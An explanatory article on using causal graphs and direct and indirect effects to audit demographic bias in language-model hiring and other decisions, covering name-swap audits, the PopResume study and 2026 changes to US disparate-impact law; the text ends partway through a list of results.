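# How social attributes affect language model decisions, and how prompts can block biased pathways

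## Social cues, decisions and causal graphs

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Employers use these models to screen job applications, and researchers are testing them on medical decisions. The text about an applicant or a patient nearly always contains some information about gender, race, age, religion or income. Researchers worry that these social attributes change a model's decisions where they should not. They draw causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, to separate the pathways through which an attribute can affect a decision. They then look for prompts (the text a user sends to a model) that block the objectionable pathways and leave the others alone.

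*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested a language model on pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings. Both profiles in a pair listed the same school, degree, past employers and age, but one carried the name Emily and the other the name Lakisha. The model read each profile separately, under a prompt that told it to act as an HR hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen. The paper adapted this design from a labour economics study published in 2004, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago under distinctively White or distinctively Black names and counted the callbacks.

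If the model answers "yes" to Emily and "no" to Lakisha, the name made the difference, since nothing else in the two profiles differs. But a model can also give different answers to the same request, so Gao and colleagues removed as much of the randomness in its word choice as the settings allowed. It is much harder to say what about the name mattered.

### Decisions and cues

The decision, written Y below, is the part of a model's answer that gives a judgment or choice about a person. It can take several forms. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models three questions about the same résumé: how qualified the candidate is on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and what total annual pay to offer. A model could favour one group on the first question and another on the third, so a claim that a model is biased means little without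 specifying which question the model answered.

A decision can also be a choice between people. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses a sentence in which a driver offers a ride to a teacher, "but she had an accident on the way". The model has to say who "she" is. It is probably the driver, since whoever is driving is more likely to have the accident. A model that has learned to associate women with teaching may pick the teacher instead. The example isolates the problem well because gender has no bearing on the correct answer.

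Li and colleagues call a decision Y unbiased when it is statistically independent of A, a social attribute that ought not to matter. This means that the decisions have the same distribution whatever the value of A. Li and colleagues leave aside cases where the attribute is a proper reason for the decision, as a patient's sex can be when choosing a treatment.

An attribute can appear openly in the text, as when a medical note begins with the patient's age and sex. More often it appears through social cues, pieces of text that let a reader work out or guess the attribute. Some cues leave little doubt. Gerszberg and colleagues used one set of popular male and female names and another of gender-neutral names, with each name followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". They treat the pronoun as an explicit signal of gender and the name alone as an implicit one.

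Real résumés contain many cues at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed word for word the same. The versions differed in the name and honorific, the pronouns, a clause on memberships and languages, and a few descriptive words that people use more often for women ("empathetic") or for men ("decisive").

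A cue meant to signal one social attribute can also signal others. "Mrs." indicates marital status as well as gender, and a first name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race. A model may also fail to infer the attribute from a cue. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind a sample of full profiles, the models mostly answered that they could not tell for the White versions. A test that swaps names therefore measures the response to names and everything they suggest, and attributing that response to race needs separate justification.

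### What a gap between groups leaves open

Suppose an employer runs a thousand real applications through a model, and the women score lower on average than the men. The model may be responding to gender, which it infers from names and pronouns. It may be responding to qualifications, if the women who applied have fewer years of experience. Or it may be responding to a background variable that gender does not affect but that correlates with gender in this pool. For example, if the women happen to be younger and the model gives older applicants higher scores, the women will score lower even though gender has no effect on the scores. Any of these explanations could produce the same two averages.

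Yu, Park and Moon (2026) explain in *PopResume* that under US employment law, a plaintiff can begin by comparing selection rates. The employer may then defend the disparity as a business necessity by showing that it arises from genuine job requirements. This defence does not cover a disparity that arises from an applicant's name or address. The size of the gap does not distinguish the two cases, so Yu and colleagues conclude that an audit has to find out how the gap arises.

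Emily and Lakisha's matched profiles have the same qualifications and background, so those factors can't explain a difference in the model's answers. But the test doesn't show how a model treats the differences that exist between real groups of applicants. Yu and colleagues object that adding a name to a finished résumé can break the relationships between attributes found among real applicants, so they built their own résumés from US population statistics to preserve those relationships. These two designs answer different questions, and a causal graph is a convenient way to show the difference.

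### Three small graphs

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. The arrows never form a loop. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X changes the distribution of Y when every other variable in the graph is held fixed. A pathway is a chain of arrows from the social attribute to the decision.

A graph for the hiring case might have one arrow directly from gender (A) to the score (Y) and a second pathway that runs from gender through years of experience to the score. Years of experience is then a mediator (W), a variable that the attribute affects and that affects the decision. Yu and colleagues split the mediators into job-relevant ones (B), such as education and experience, and proxies (R), such as name and address, which signal group membership but have no bearing on merit. Background variables (Z), such as age in the example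 above, have arrows into the mediators and the score but no arrow from A.

A causal graph is a set of assumptions. Bulbulia (2024) points out in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* that leaving out an arrow is as much a claim as drawing one. Two researchers who disagree about a graph will interpret the same data differently, and the data alone often cannot settle which of them is right.

Three patterns of arrows determine where associations come from and how an analyst can remove them by conditioning. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases that share the same value of it, or adjusting for it statistically.

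In the **chain** A → W → Y, gender (A) affects years of experience (W), which affect the score (Y), so gender and score are associated. If this is the only pathway, conditioning on experience blocks the association, and men and women with exactly ten years of experience score alike. Whether to condition depends on the question. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives the example of exercise, which lowers the risk of heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol. A researcher who compares only people with equal cholesterol will underestimate the benefit of exercise. Similarly, an auditor who compares only applicants with equal experience will miss the effect of gender that runs through experience.

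In a **common cause** structure (A ← Z → Y), Z affects both A and Y. For example, the region where someone grew up may affect their religion and also the quality of their local schools, which in turn affects their score. Religion and score will then be correlated even if religion has no effect on the score. Conditioning on the middle variable, region, also blocks the association here.

Failing to condition on a relevant variable can reverse a comparison. Glymour cites 1986 data on two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a newer, less invasive procedure. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones, against 86.7% for the newer procedure, and 73.0% of large stones, against 68.8%. Yet for all stones together, the newer procedure had the higher success rate, 82.6% against 78.0%. Each treatment group had 350 patients, but 263 of those who had open surgery had large stones, which are hard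 to clear, compared with 80 in the other group. Stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of success, so the overall comparison did not separate the effect of the treatment from the difficulty of the case. Comparing average scores between two groups of applicants can lead to the same error.

**A common effect: A → C ← B.** Here, conditioning on C opens an association between A and B instead of blocking one. For example, diet and exercise both affect body weight. If they are otherwise unrelated, knowing how much someone exercises doesn't help you guess what they eat. Among people of the same weight, it does help, because someone who hardly moves and still weighs no more than the others probably eats less. Statisticians call C a collider, and conditioning on one of its effects also opens the association.

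In hiring, if a firm interviews applicants who have either a strong degree or long experience, the two will tend not to occur together among interviewees, whatever their relationship among all applicants. Choosing whom to include conditions the data, even if nobody deliberately adjusts for anything. This kind of process, called selection, also shapes the text that language models learn from.

"Controlling for everything" is therefore bad advice. Chains and common causes are also hard to tell apart, because both produce an association that disappears on conditioning. If the gap between religious groups vanishes when an auditor compares applicants from the same region, the auditor cannot tell from the data whether region is a cause of religion or a consequence of it. If it is a consequence, religion had an effect through region and the comparison hid it, whereas if it is a cause, religion had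 no effect through region. The auditor needs knowledge from outside the data to determine the direction of the arrows.

### Observing a value and setting it

Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* that yellow fingertips may help predict gum disease. Smoking stains the fingers and damages the gums, so cleaning the fingers would not help the gums. Observing a variable's value is therefore different from setting it.

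The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of Y among cases in which A happens to equal a, while P(Y | do(A = a)) is the distribution of Y when someone intervenes to make A equal a. *Causality, mediation and time* describes an intervention as removing the arrows that point into the variable and leaving the rest of the graph in place. Common causes therefore no longer influence the variable. For example, an auditor who sorts existing résumés by the applicants' religion also picks up regional differences, but can avoid this by rewriting only the line that mentions religion.

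With people, this second comparison is never fully available. Each person receives only one treatment or the other, so one of the two outcomes is never observed. Bulbulia calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. With a language model, however, an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names in separate queries, and the first answer does not affect the second. Gerszberg and colleagues did this, sending every combination of name and résumé as a new request.

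Changing the name on a résumé from Emily to Lakisha changes only a proxy for the applicant's social group. The rest of the résumé stays the same, although an applicant who had grown up in another group might have had a different school and a different first job. A paired test can therefore show that a model responds to a name, but it does not measure the pathways through qualifications.

### Black-box access and the dependence on prompts

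The variables inside the model are harder to reach, because most users have only black-box access. They can send inputs and read outputs, but they cannot see or change the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or its activations (the values it computes while processing a text). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, and white-box access, which gives full access to the system, including the ability to train it further. Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning that their developers do not release the weights.

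This rules out most of the known remedies for bias. Someone who has the weights can retrain a model on more balanced data or change how it picks its words. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that prompting was largely the only viable option for closed models. This was slightly overstated at the time, since OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its models, meaning train them further on their own examples, without access to the weights. The claim has since become more accurate. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed this service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models with published weights are still an alternative for those who can run them. Everyone else can change the model's input, by editing the case or adding instructions to it.

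An added instruction is weaker than a causal intervention. Li and colleagues state explicitly that a prompt does not set any variable inside the model, because the internal representations of gender or occupation existed before the prompt and the user cannot access them. Even if the prompt tells the model to disregard gender, the arrow from gender to the decision may well remain.

Debiasing prompts, as users have written them so far, mostly take one of these forms:

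- An instruction to ignore the attribute or to be fair, for example "Do not answer the question using gender information".
- Balanced examples, placed before the real question, in which the pronoun changes and the correct answer stays the same.
- A request to reason step by step before giving the answer.

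## Separating direct from indirect effects

Prompting a model to ignore gender might stop it from responding to a name but still leave a gender gap that comes from differences in years of experience. To find out what the prompt did, an auditor needs to measure the effect through each pathway separately. Statisticians define these effects by comparing average outcomes, some of which never occur, such as the score a woman would get if the model treated her as a man but her career stayed the same.

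Let a0 and a1 be the two values of the attribute being compared, here women and men. Y(a1) is the score an applicant would get if someone could set the applicant's gender to male, and W(a1) is the experience the applicant would then have. Y(a1, W(a0)) is the score the applicant would get if the model treated them as a man but they had the experience they would have had as a woman. E is the average over all applicants.

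### Total, direct and indirect effects

- **Total effect:** E[Y(a1)] − E[Y(a0)]. This is how much the average score would change if every applicant were a man instead of a woman, including whatever that would do to their careers.
- **Natural direct effect:** E[Y(a1, W(a0))] − E[Y(a0)]. This is how much the average would change if the model treated everyone as a man, but they all kept the experience they would have had as women.
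- **Natural indirect effect:** E[Y(a1)] − E[Y(a1, W(a0))]. Here the model treats everyone as a man throughout, and only their experience changes, from what they would have had as women to what they would have had as men.

The mixed term appears in the direct and indirect effects with opposite signs, so it cancels when they are added, leaving the total effect. The word "natural" means that each applicant has the experience they would have had under one gender or the other. A *controlled* direct effect is the effect of changing gender while experience is held at one chosen value, such as ten years.

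Suppose a model scores applicants like this:

| | Share with long experience | Score with long experience | Score without it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Men | 60% | 76 | 56 | 68 |

We assume for now that there are no background variables, so the men's figures also show how the women would have scored as men. The averages are equal, so the total effect is 0. With the women's experience and the men's scores, the average would be 0.4 × 76 + 0.6 × 56 = 64. This is 4 points below the women's actual average, so the direct effect of being male is −4. Changing from the women's experience to the men's then raises the average from 64 to 68, so the indirect effect is +4.

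An auditor who compared only the averages, which are equal, would miss that every man in this pool scores 4 points less than a woman with the same experience. Averages are also a poor test of a debiasing prompt. If a prompt removed the direct effect completely, men would score 80 and 60 like the women, which would raise the men's average to 72 and create a 4-point gap between the averages.

Direct effects can also cancel out across groups. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes an imaginary start-up that hires young women 20 percentage points less often than equally educated young men, and older men 20 points less often than equally educated older women. Half the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect over the whole pool is zero. Calculating it separately for each age group reveals both disparities. Calculating it for female applicants alone shows a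 disadvantage of 3.6 points, because more than half of them are young. A direct effect of zero is weak evidence of equal treatment unless the auditor has also looked within groups.

### The standard fairness model

Real applicants differ in background as well as experience. The standard fairness model, Plečko and Bareinboim's template for causal graphs of this kind, has the same arrows as the earlier hiring graph and divides all the variables into the same four groups: the social attribute A, the background variables Z, the mediators W and the decision Y. It also allows A and Z to be correlated because of something outside the graph.

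The template requires fewer assumptions than a full causal graph, since the variables within a group can affect each other in any way. Plečko and Bareinboim apply it to an algorithm that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. The algorithm classed non-White people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White people. They treat race as A, put age and gender in Z, and put juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge in W. The 9-point gap could then come from race directly, from criminal records, or from differences in age and gender between the groups.

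In general, the observed gap splits into three parts:

E[Y | A = a1] − E[Y | A = a0] = natural direct effect + natural indirect effect + spurious effect

The spurious effect is the part of the gap that would exist even if the attribute influenced nothing. It arises because the groups differ in their background variables. *Fair Enough?* (2023) distinguishes the effects by their position in the graph, with direct and indirect effects coming causally after A and spurious effects coming before it.

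Suppose that, in the example above, older applicants also get 10 extra points, half the men and 30% of the women are older, and age has no bearing on experience. The men's average is now 73 and the women's is 71. The employer sees only this 2-point gap in favour of men, which is entirely spurious because the direct effect of −4 and the indirect effect of +4 still cancel. "Spurious" means only that gender did not cause the gap. The extra points for age may still be unfair to younger applicants.

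Plečko and Bareinboim also apply the split to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. In their simplified model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which accept 80% of applicants, while the other departments accept 10%. Gender has no direct effect, and the whole gap comes from choice of department. But a university that favoured men by 14 points in every department would show the same gap if men and women applied to the same departments. More data on overall admission rates would not distinguish the two universities.

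Formulas differ slightly between papers. Plečko and Bareinboim measure the indirect effect for the reverse change, from a1 to a0, and therefore subtract it. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) does the same, but averages the direct and indirect effects over one observed group, such as the women. An effect that is zero when averaged over everyone can be nonzero when averaged over one group, as the start-up example shows.

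### Job-relevant mediators and proxies

US law treats the pathways differently. The disparate treatment doctrine bars an employer from using the protected attribute in the decision, and Plečko and Bareinboim connect this doctrine with the direct effect. Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group, though an employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity. A single indirect effect is too coarse to assess that defence, because it combines the points an applicant gains through experience with those gained through an address.

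Yu and colleagues calculate separate indirect effects for the job-relevant mediators B and the proxies R. They call the pathway through R "redlining", after the practice of refusing loans or services to people in certain neighbourhoods. They acknowledge that this division depends on the law and the job, and that other auditors may sort the variables differently.

Splitting the indirect effect this way gives different results depending on whether B or R changes first. Suppose the model already treats everyone as a man, and the average score is 60 when B and R both have the values they would have for women. Changing only B to the men's values gives 64, changing only R gives 62, and changing both gives 70, so the indirect effect is 10 points. This could happen if the model gave more credit for a long career under a male name. If B changes first, it accounts for 4 points and R for the other 6.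 If R changes first, it accounts for 2 points and B for the other 8.

The mediators may also affect each other. An applicant's address can determine which jobs are within reach, so changing the address first may also change the applicant's experience. The graph does not identify one order as correct, so Yu and colleagues average the effects from both orders. In the example, B gets (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 points and R gets (2 + 6) / 2 = 4, which again add up to 10.

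This average divides the total effect fairly, but it does not predict the result of any particular change. If an employer kept the men's qualifications and replaced their names and addresses with those the applicants would have had as women, the average score would fall by 6 points, from 70 to 64, although the averaged effect of R is only 4. An auditor who wants to know what removing the proxies would achieve should calculate the effect with R changed first.

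An auditor must also decide how to classify a pathway that runs through both kinds of mediator, such as gender → address → experience → score. In Yu and colleagues' formulas, this pathway counts as a proxy effect, because experience changes along with the address. Okanović and colleagues, whose method removes chosen effects from text that a model generates, would allow it, because they permit any pathway that contains at least one job-relevant variable. Whether someone who lost job opportunities because of where they lived would have a complaint therefore depends on which rule the auditor uses, and choosing the rule is a legal and moral decision.

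### Estimating the effects from data

No employer's records show how a woman would have scored as a man with her own career. Under the standard fairness model, however, an analyst can calculate the average from people who do appear in the records:

E[Y(a1, W(a0))] = Σ E[Y | a1, w, z] · P(w | a0, z) · P(z), summed over all values w and z

For each age, the formula takes the average score of men of that age at each level of experience and weights it by the share of women of that age who have that level of experience. It then averages the results over the ages in the whole pool. The calculation that gave 64 in the first example used the same formula without the background variables.

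The result is correct only if, after the analyst accounts for Z, no unrecorded factor influences any two of gender, experience and the score. For example, ambitious people may have longer careers and also write better résumés. If nobody recorded writing quality, the formula will attribute some of its effect on the score to experience.

The analyst must also put each variable in the right group. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a background variable, while Yu and colleagues treat address as a proxy, which means the attribute affects it. An analyst using the first classification would call a gap between neighbourhoods spurious, while one using the second could call the same gap evidence of redlining. To decide which is right, the analyst has to know how people came to live where they do.

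Finally, the two groups have to overlap. If no man in the pool has the same experience and age as a certain woman, there is no man's score to compare with hers. This problem is severe with thousands of first names, so Yu and colleagues group names as male-typical, female-typical or neutral, and also by the generation they suggest. They also group the US states into four regions.

Part of the task is easier with a language model than with a human employer. Apart from chance, the model's score depends only on the text, which an auditor who writes the résumés knows in full. Yu and colleagues therefore generate their résumés from recorded variables by fixed rules. But P(w | a0, z) describes the careers of real women, so an auditor can't learn it by querying a model.

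Working with text also changes the meaning of "direct". If a résumé does not state the applicant's gender, the model can respond to gender only through something else in the text, such as the name. Anything in the text that gender affects is a mediator, so the direct effect would be zero if every mediator were recorded. Yu and colleagues report direct effects for such résumés. They attribute these effects to the model inferring gender from names or education and using that inference in its score.

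Their grouping of names may be part of the explanation. They class a name as typical of a gender if the probability of that gender exceeds 75%, so a name that is 70% female and one that is 70% male both count as neutral. If the model scores these two names differently, the difference isn't counted as an effect of the name category, and some of it can be counted in the direct effect instead. For a language model, a direct effect is best understood as an effect through cues that the analyst did not record in enough detail.

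### What a name swap measures

A name-swap test like the one with Emily and Lakisha changes only the name, so it needs few of these assumptions. It measures the effect of a cue in a fixed text. An auditor who treats the name as standing for the attribute can interpret the result as a controlled direct effect. In the first numerical example, a perfect swap test would measure the −4 but not the +4 that operates through experience.

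The result also depends on the text around the name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman et al., 2025) reports that in the 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, and a better résumé raised the number of callbacks more for White names than for Black ones. The size of the name effect therefore varied with the quality of the résumé. An auditor who tests a model on one template learns only about that template. To draw conclusions about an employer's applicants, the auditor needs a range of résumés like those the employer receives.

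These effects don't measure what it would mean to have lived as a member of another group. Some critics argue that the comparison behind them is incoherent for race.

### Changing race while everything else stays the same

In Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, a US employment case, the court said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Judea Pearl quotes this sentence, and an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) discusses it. Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this question is a mistaken way to think about discrimination.

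Statisticians in the tradition of Donald Rubin and Paul Holland had already objected on more practical grounds that a cause is something one could do to a person at a given time, and nobody can change a person's race just before a job interview. Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, does not think this is the real difficulty, since an experimenter can imitate such a change. Her objection rests on the view that racial categories are products of slavery, segregation, immigration law and other social practices, and consist of the meanings and inequalities these practices created. Race in this sense shapes a person's schooling, neighbourhood and medical care, and how others interpret that person. If an analyst removes all of that to isolate race, only physical markers remain, and without social meaning these would matter no more than freckles.

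She compares the exercise to measuring the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay while holding history, institutions, culture and language fixed, which would leave nothing recognisable as either country to compare.

The argument applies to matched résumés too. If a researcher gives a Black and a White applicant the same high school diploma, an employer may still assume that they received different educations because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools. The researcher could name a particular school instead, but the employer may make other assumptions about a Black graduate of a mostly White school. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present a credential. She still considers audits valuable evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade people because most of us agree that applicants with these credentials *ought* to be treated the same, a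 moral judgment that the experiment itself cannot establish.

Splitting the effect by pathway does not avoid the objection. A companion essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that the analyst still changes race at the top of the diagram and then decides which effects are fair. If race partly consists of inequalities in schooling and work, the arrow from race to education connects race to part of itself.

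The most common reply, which Kohler-Hausmann attributes to the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, is to study the decision-maker instead of the applicant. The experimenter changes the race that the employer perceives when the employer reads the application, and can hold the applicant's life before that moment fixed without contradiction. Greiner and Rubin accept that this approach requires "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". It also requires that perceiving a person as Black means the same thing to every employer, however the perception came about.

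This reply suits language models well because the model is the decision-maker, the text is the treatment, and the auditor can repeat the experiment as often as needed. But the auditor controls only the signal. The earlier tests with full profiles showed that a model may not report any group when asked to identify one, so a weak response to a name could mean that the model treats groups equally or that it didn't recognise the cue.

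Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what an employer perceives. They imagine that an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches shows people a woman waving a stick and muttering. In one version she has a pointed hat and a warty nose. Those who take her for a witch see someone casting a spell with a wand, while the others see someone talking to herself and moving a branch. The two groups are therefore judging different acts, even though the movements are identical.

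Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite experiments in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal record. A researcher could add details to résumés to cancel these beliefs. But if the beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, doing so removes part of the effect under study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to such experiments, but they want researchers to state what they count as part of race, and which differences in treatment they consider unjust and why.

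Mossé and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think race can still be a cause in a causal model. They compare it to colour. If a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, being crimson and being red are both causes of the peck, at different levels of detail, and nobody can change the colour from red to blue without also changing the shade. In their account, race is likewise a higher-level description of many social and physical features. Changing it always means changing some of those features, so the demand to change race *alone* is unreasonable. The analyst must say which features make up race in the model, and critics can then dispute that choice.

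Mossé and colleagues note that a higher-level cause works well as a summary when the different ways of changing it have nearly the same effect on the outcome. An auditor can test whether race meets this condition for a language model by changing the name, a membership in an ethnic association, and an explicit statement of race, each in a separate version of the same résumé. If the score changes by a similar amount each time, the auditor can reasonably describe the result as an effect of race on the model's decision. If only the name changes the score, the auditor should report an effect of names.

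## Pathways measured in hiring

Most audits of hiring models change a name on a résumé or compare selection rates, and neither method separates direct, job-relevant and proxy effects. Yu and colleagues built the PopResume dataset to estimate all three for the same model and applicant pool. How they built the résumés affects how their results should be interpreted.

### Résumés built from population data

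The dataset contains 60,884 synthetic résumés in five occupations: 17,632 for registered nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and auditors, and 5,910 for construction labourers. Each résumé starts as a row of variables. Yu and colleagues took gender, race, age, state and education from people aged 18 to 44 in a 2023 US population survey. They predicted years of experience using a second survey, which follows households over time. They drew first names from Social Security records based on gender and age, and surnames from census data based on race.

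Fixed rules then turn each row into text. For example, a person with less than three years of experience gets one past job, and a person with more than ten years gets up to four. The women in the dataset therefore have roughly the same education and experience as women in these occupations in the surveys. The résumés do not state anyone's gender or race.

Four models read the résumés as text: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Four vision models read them as images, with and without a computer-generated portrait: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Each model also received a job description and scored the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, two social attributes (gender and race) and four models per format make 120 evaluation cases.

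The total effects of gender were small. Across the 20 cases with text models, they ranged from 2.8 points in favour of women to 2.4 points in favour of men. All four text models favoured men as accountants, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini favoured women as construction labourers.

### Five patterns

Yu and colleagues count an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. They describe five patterns, and a single case can show more than one.

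| Pattern | Cases | Example (positive numbers favour men or White applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé states no gender or race | 49 of 80 | Gemini, accountants, gender: +5.3 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 | Mistral, construction labourers, gender: −2.4 and +2.7 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Llama, teachers, gender: +0.8 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 | Gemini, software developers, race: −0.8 |
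| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 | Llama, software developers, gender: +2.8 and −1.5 |

The first row leaves out the 40 cases with photos, since a photo can reveal gender and race.

The total effect of gender on GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers was 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Men gained 1.6 points through their qualifications but lost 0.8 through proxies and 0.9 through the direct effect.

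The counts for "qualifications only" and "proxies only" are less reliable than the others because they depend on the other effects being absent, and an interval that includes zero does not show that. In one proxies-only case, the interval for the effect through qualifications runs from −0.37 to 0.02, so a slightly larger sample might have moved the case to another row.

### Direct effects without a direct pathway

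Yu and colleagues found significant direct effects in 49 of 80 cases, too many to attribute to chance, which would produce only about four. They suggest that the models infer gender or race and use it in the score, but the rules that generate the résumés cast doubt on this explanation.

Gender can affect the text only through the first name, the state, the level of education and the years of experience. The email address comes from the name, and the graduation year comes from age and degree. The schools and task descriptions come from lists that do not depend on gender. Since the dataset records all four as mediators, the true direct effect of gender is zero.

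The nonzero estimates must therefore come from the analysis, and may be partly caused by the grouping of names described earlier. The analysis also merges seven education levels into three, so associate's and bachelor's degrees count as the same. If a model scores bachelor's degrees higher, and more of the men than the women in the merged group have one, the difference in scores can appear as direct gender discrimination even though the model responded to a qualification.

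The detail lost by grouping names into categories probably does not explain most of the gender results. A model that favors female names should favor them both between and within categories, which would give the direct and proxy effects the same sign. Both effects were significant in 21 of the 40 gender cases without photos, and they had opposite signs in 15 of those 21. For example, Gemini's direct effect for accountants was +5.3 and its proxy effect was −6.2.

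A lack of overlap between the groups is a more likely cause. Separating the two effects requires an estimate of how men with women's names would score. Such men are rare in the data, so the estimate depends on a few people or on a statistical model's prediction. If the estimate is 3 points too high, the direct effect rises by 3 points and the indirect effect falls by 3, because the two must add up to the total. The confidence intervals are consistent with this explanation. For Mistral's scores of accountants, the interval for the direct effect is almost seven times as wide as the one for the total.

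Errors of this kind largely cancel when the direct and proxy effects are added, so their sum is more reliable than either part. This sum measures all the effects of gender that do not run through qualifications. For software developers, it favoured women by 1.6 to 2.1 points in all four text models, while qualifications favoured men by 1.4 to 2.8 points. The dataset therefore shows opposing pathways, though it cannot reliably separate the direct effect from the proxies.

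Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on models with known bias. They suggest building models whose decisions change by a known amount in response to a name or a qualification, then checking whether the method recovers that amount. A simple version would replace the language model with a formula that uses only education and experience. Any direct or proxy effect the method then estimated would be an error.

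Photos create a direct pathway, because the portrait generator receives the applicant's gender, race and age. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. The largest change was in InternVL2's scores for construction labourers, where the direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. GPT-4o's direct effects of race were close to zero without photos, but with photos they favoured non-White applicants by 0.4 to 0.9 points in four of the five occupations.

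Other features of the portraits may cause part of these changes. For instance, the generator may give men and women different hairstyles or glasses, and Yu and colleagues did not control for such differences.

### Justified and unjustified disparities in US law

The distinction between job-relevant variables and proxies comes from disparate-impact law under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An employer who shows that a policy serves a legitimate business purpose can still lose if the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative exists (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026).

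Auditors often check for disparities with the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to nine language models and about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. A candidate counted as selected if their score was at least the model's median. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates, a ratio of 0.77. Eight of the nine models fell below 0.8 for race, and none did for gender.

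The researchers work for Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, and their paper promotes the company's model as fairer. Their data cannot show what caused the gaps. They removed names and locations from the résumés, so the remaining disparity could come from qualifications, other cues or differences in the jobs people applied for. Only a difference in qualifications would support a business-necessity defence.

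The federal government has largely turned against this area of law in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office wants to require employers to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It also wants plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and to identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer.

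On December 8, 2026, the EEOC approved a final rule withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on employee selection (SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, 2026). The 2–1 vote ended the four-fifths rule as a federal standard but left disparate-impact liability under Title VII in place (TrustList, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, 2026). The same day, the agency dropped a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report their workforce demographics (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026).

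Workers can therefore still sue, but they can expect less help from the federal government. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. If judges adopted its standard, an employer might be able to defend using an applicant's address because a short commute is convenient, which would change which variables count as job-relevant and which count as proxies. Plaintiffs would also find pathway analysis more useful, because they would need stricter proof of causation.

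Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law applies the same test to any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Applying that test to a model requires evidence about how it responds to qualifications, which researchers can collect more easily if they control the résumés completely.

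### Randomised profiles

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (January 2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues tested how Gemini 2.0 Flash rates profiles of freelance software developers in France. The researchers work for Malt, a freelance marketplace that uses this model. They chose a few realistic values for each attribute, such as one, five or nine years of experience, and wrote a profile for every combination, 10,800 in all. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked the model to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 for each of the 172,800 pairs.

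This is called a full factorial design. Because every combination appears equally often, no attribute correlates with any other, and a difference in average scores between two values measures the effect of that attribute. Relative to a strong candidate, the main effects were:

- Too little experience: −2.25 points
- No track record on the platform: −1.2
- Skills far from those requested: −0.7
- A bachelor's degree instead of a master's: −0.06
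- A female European name instead of a male one: +0.002
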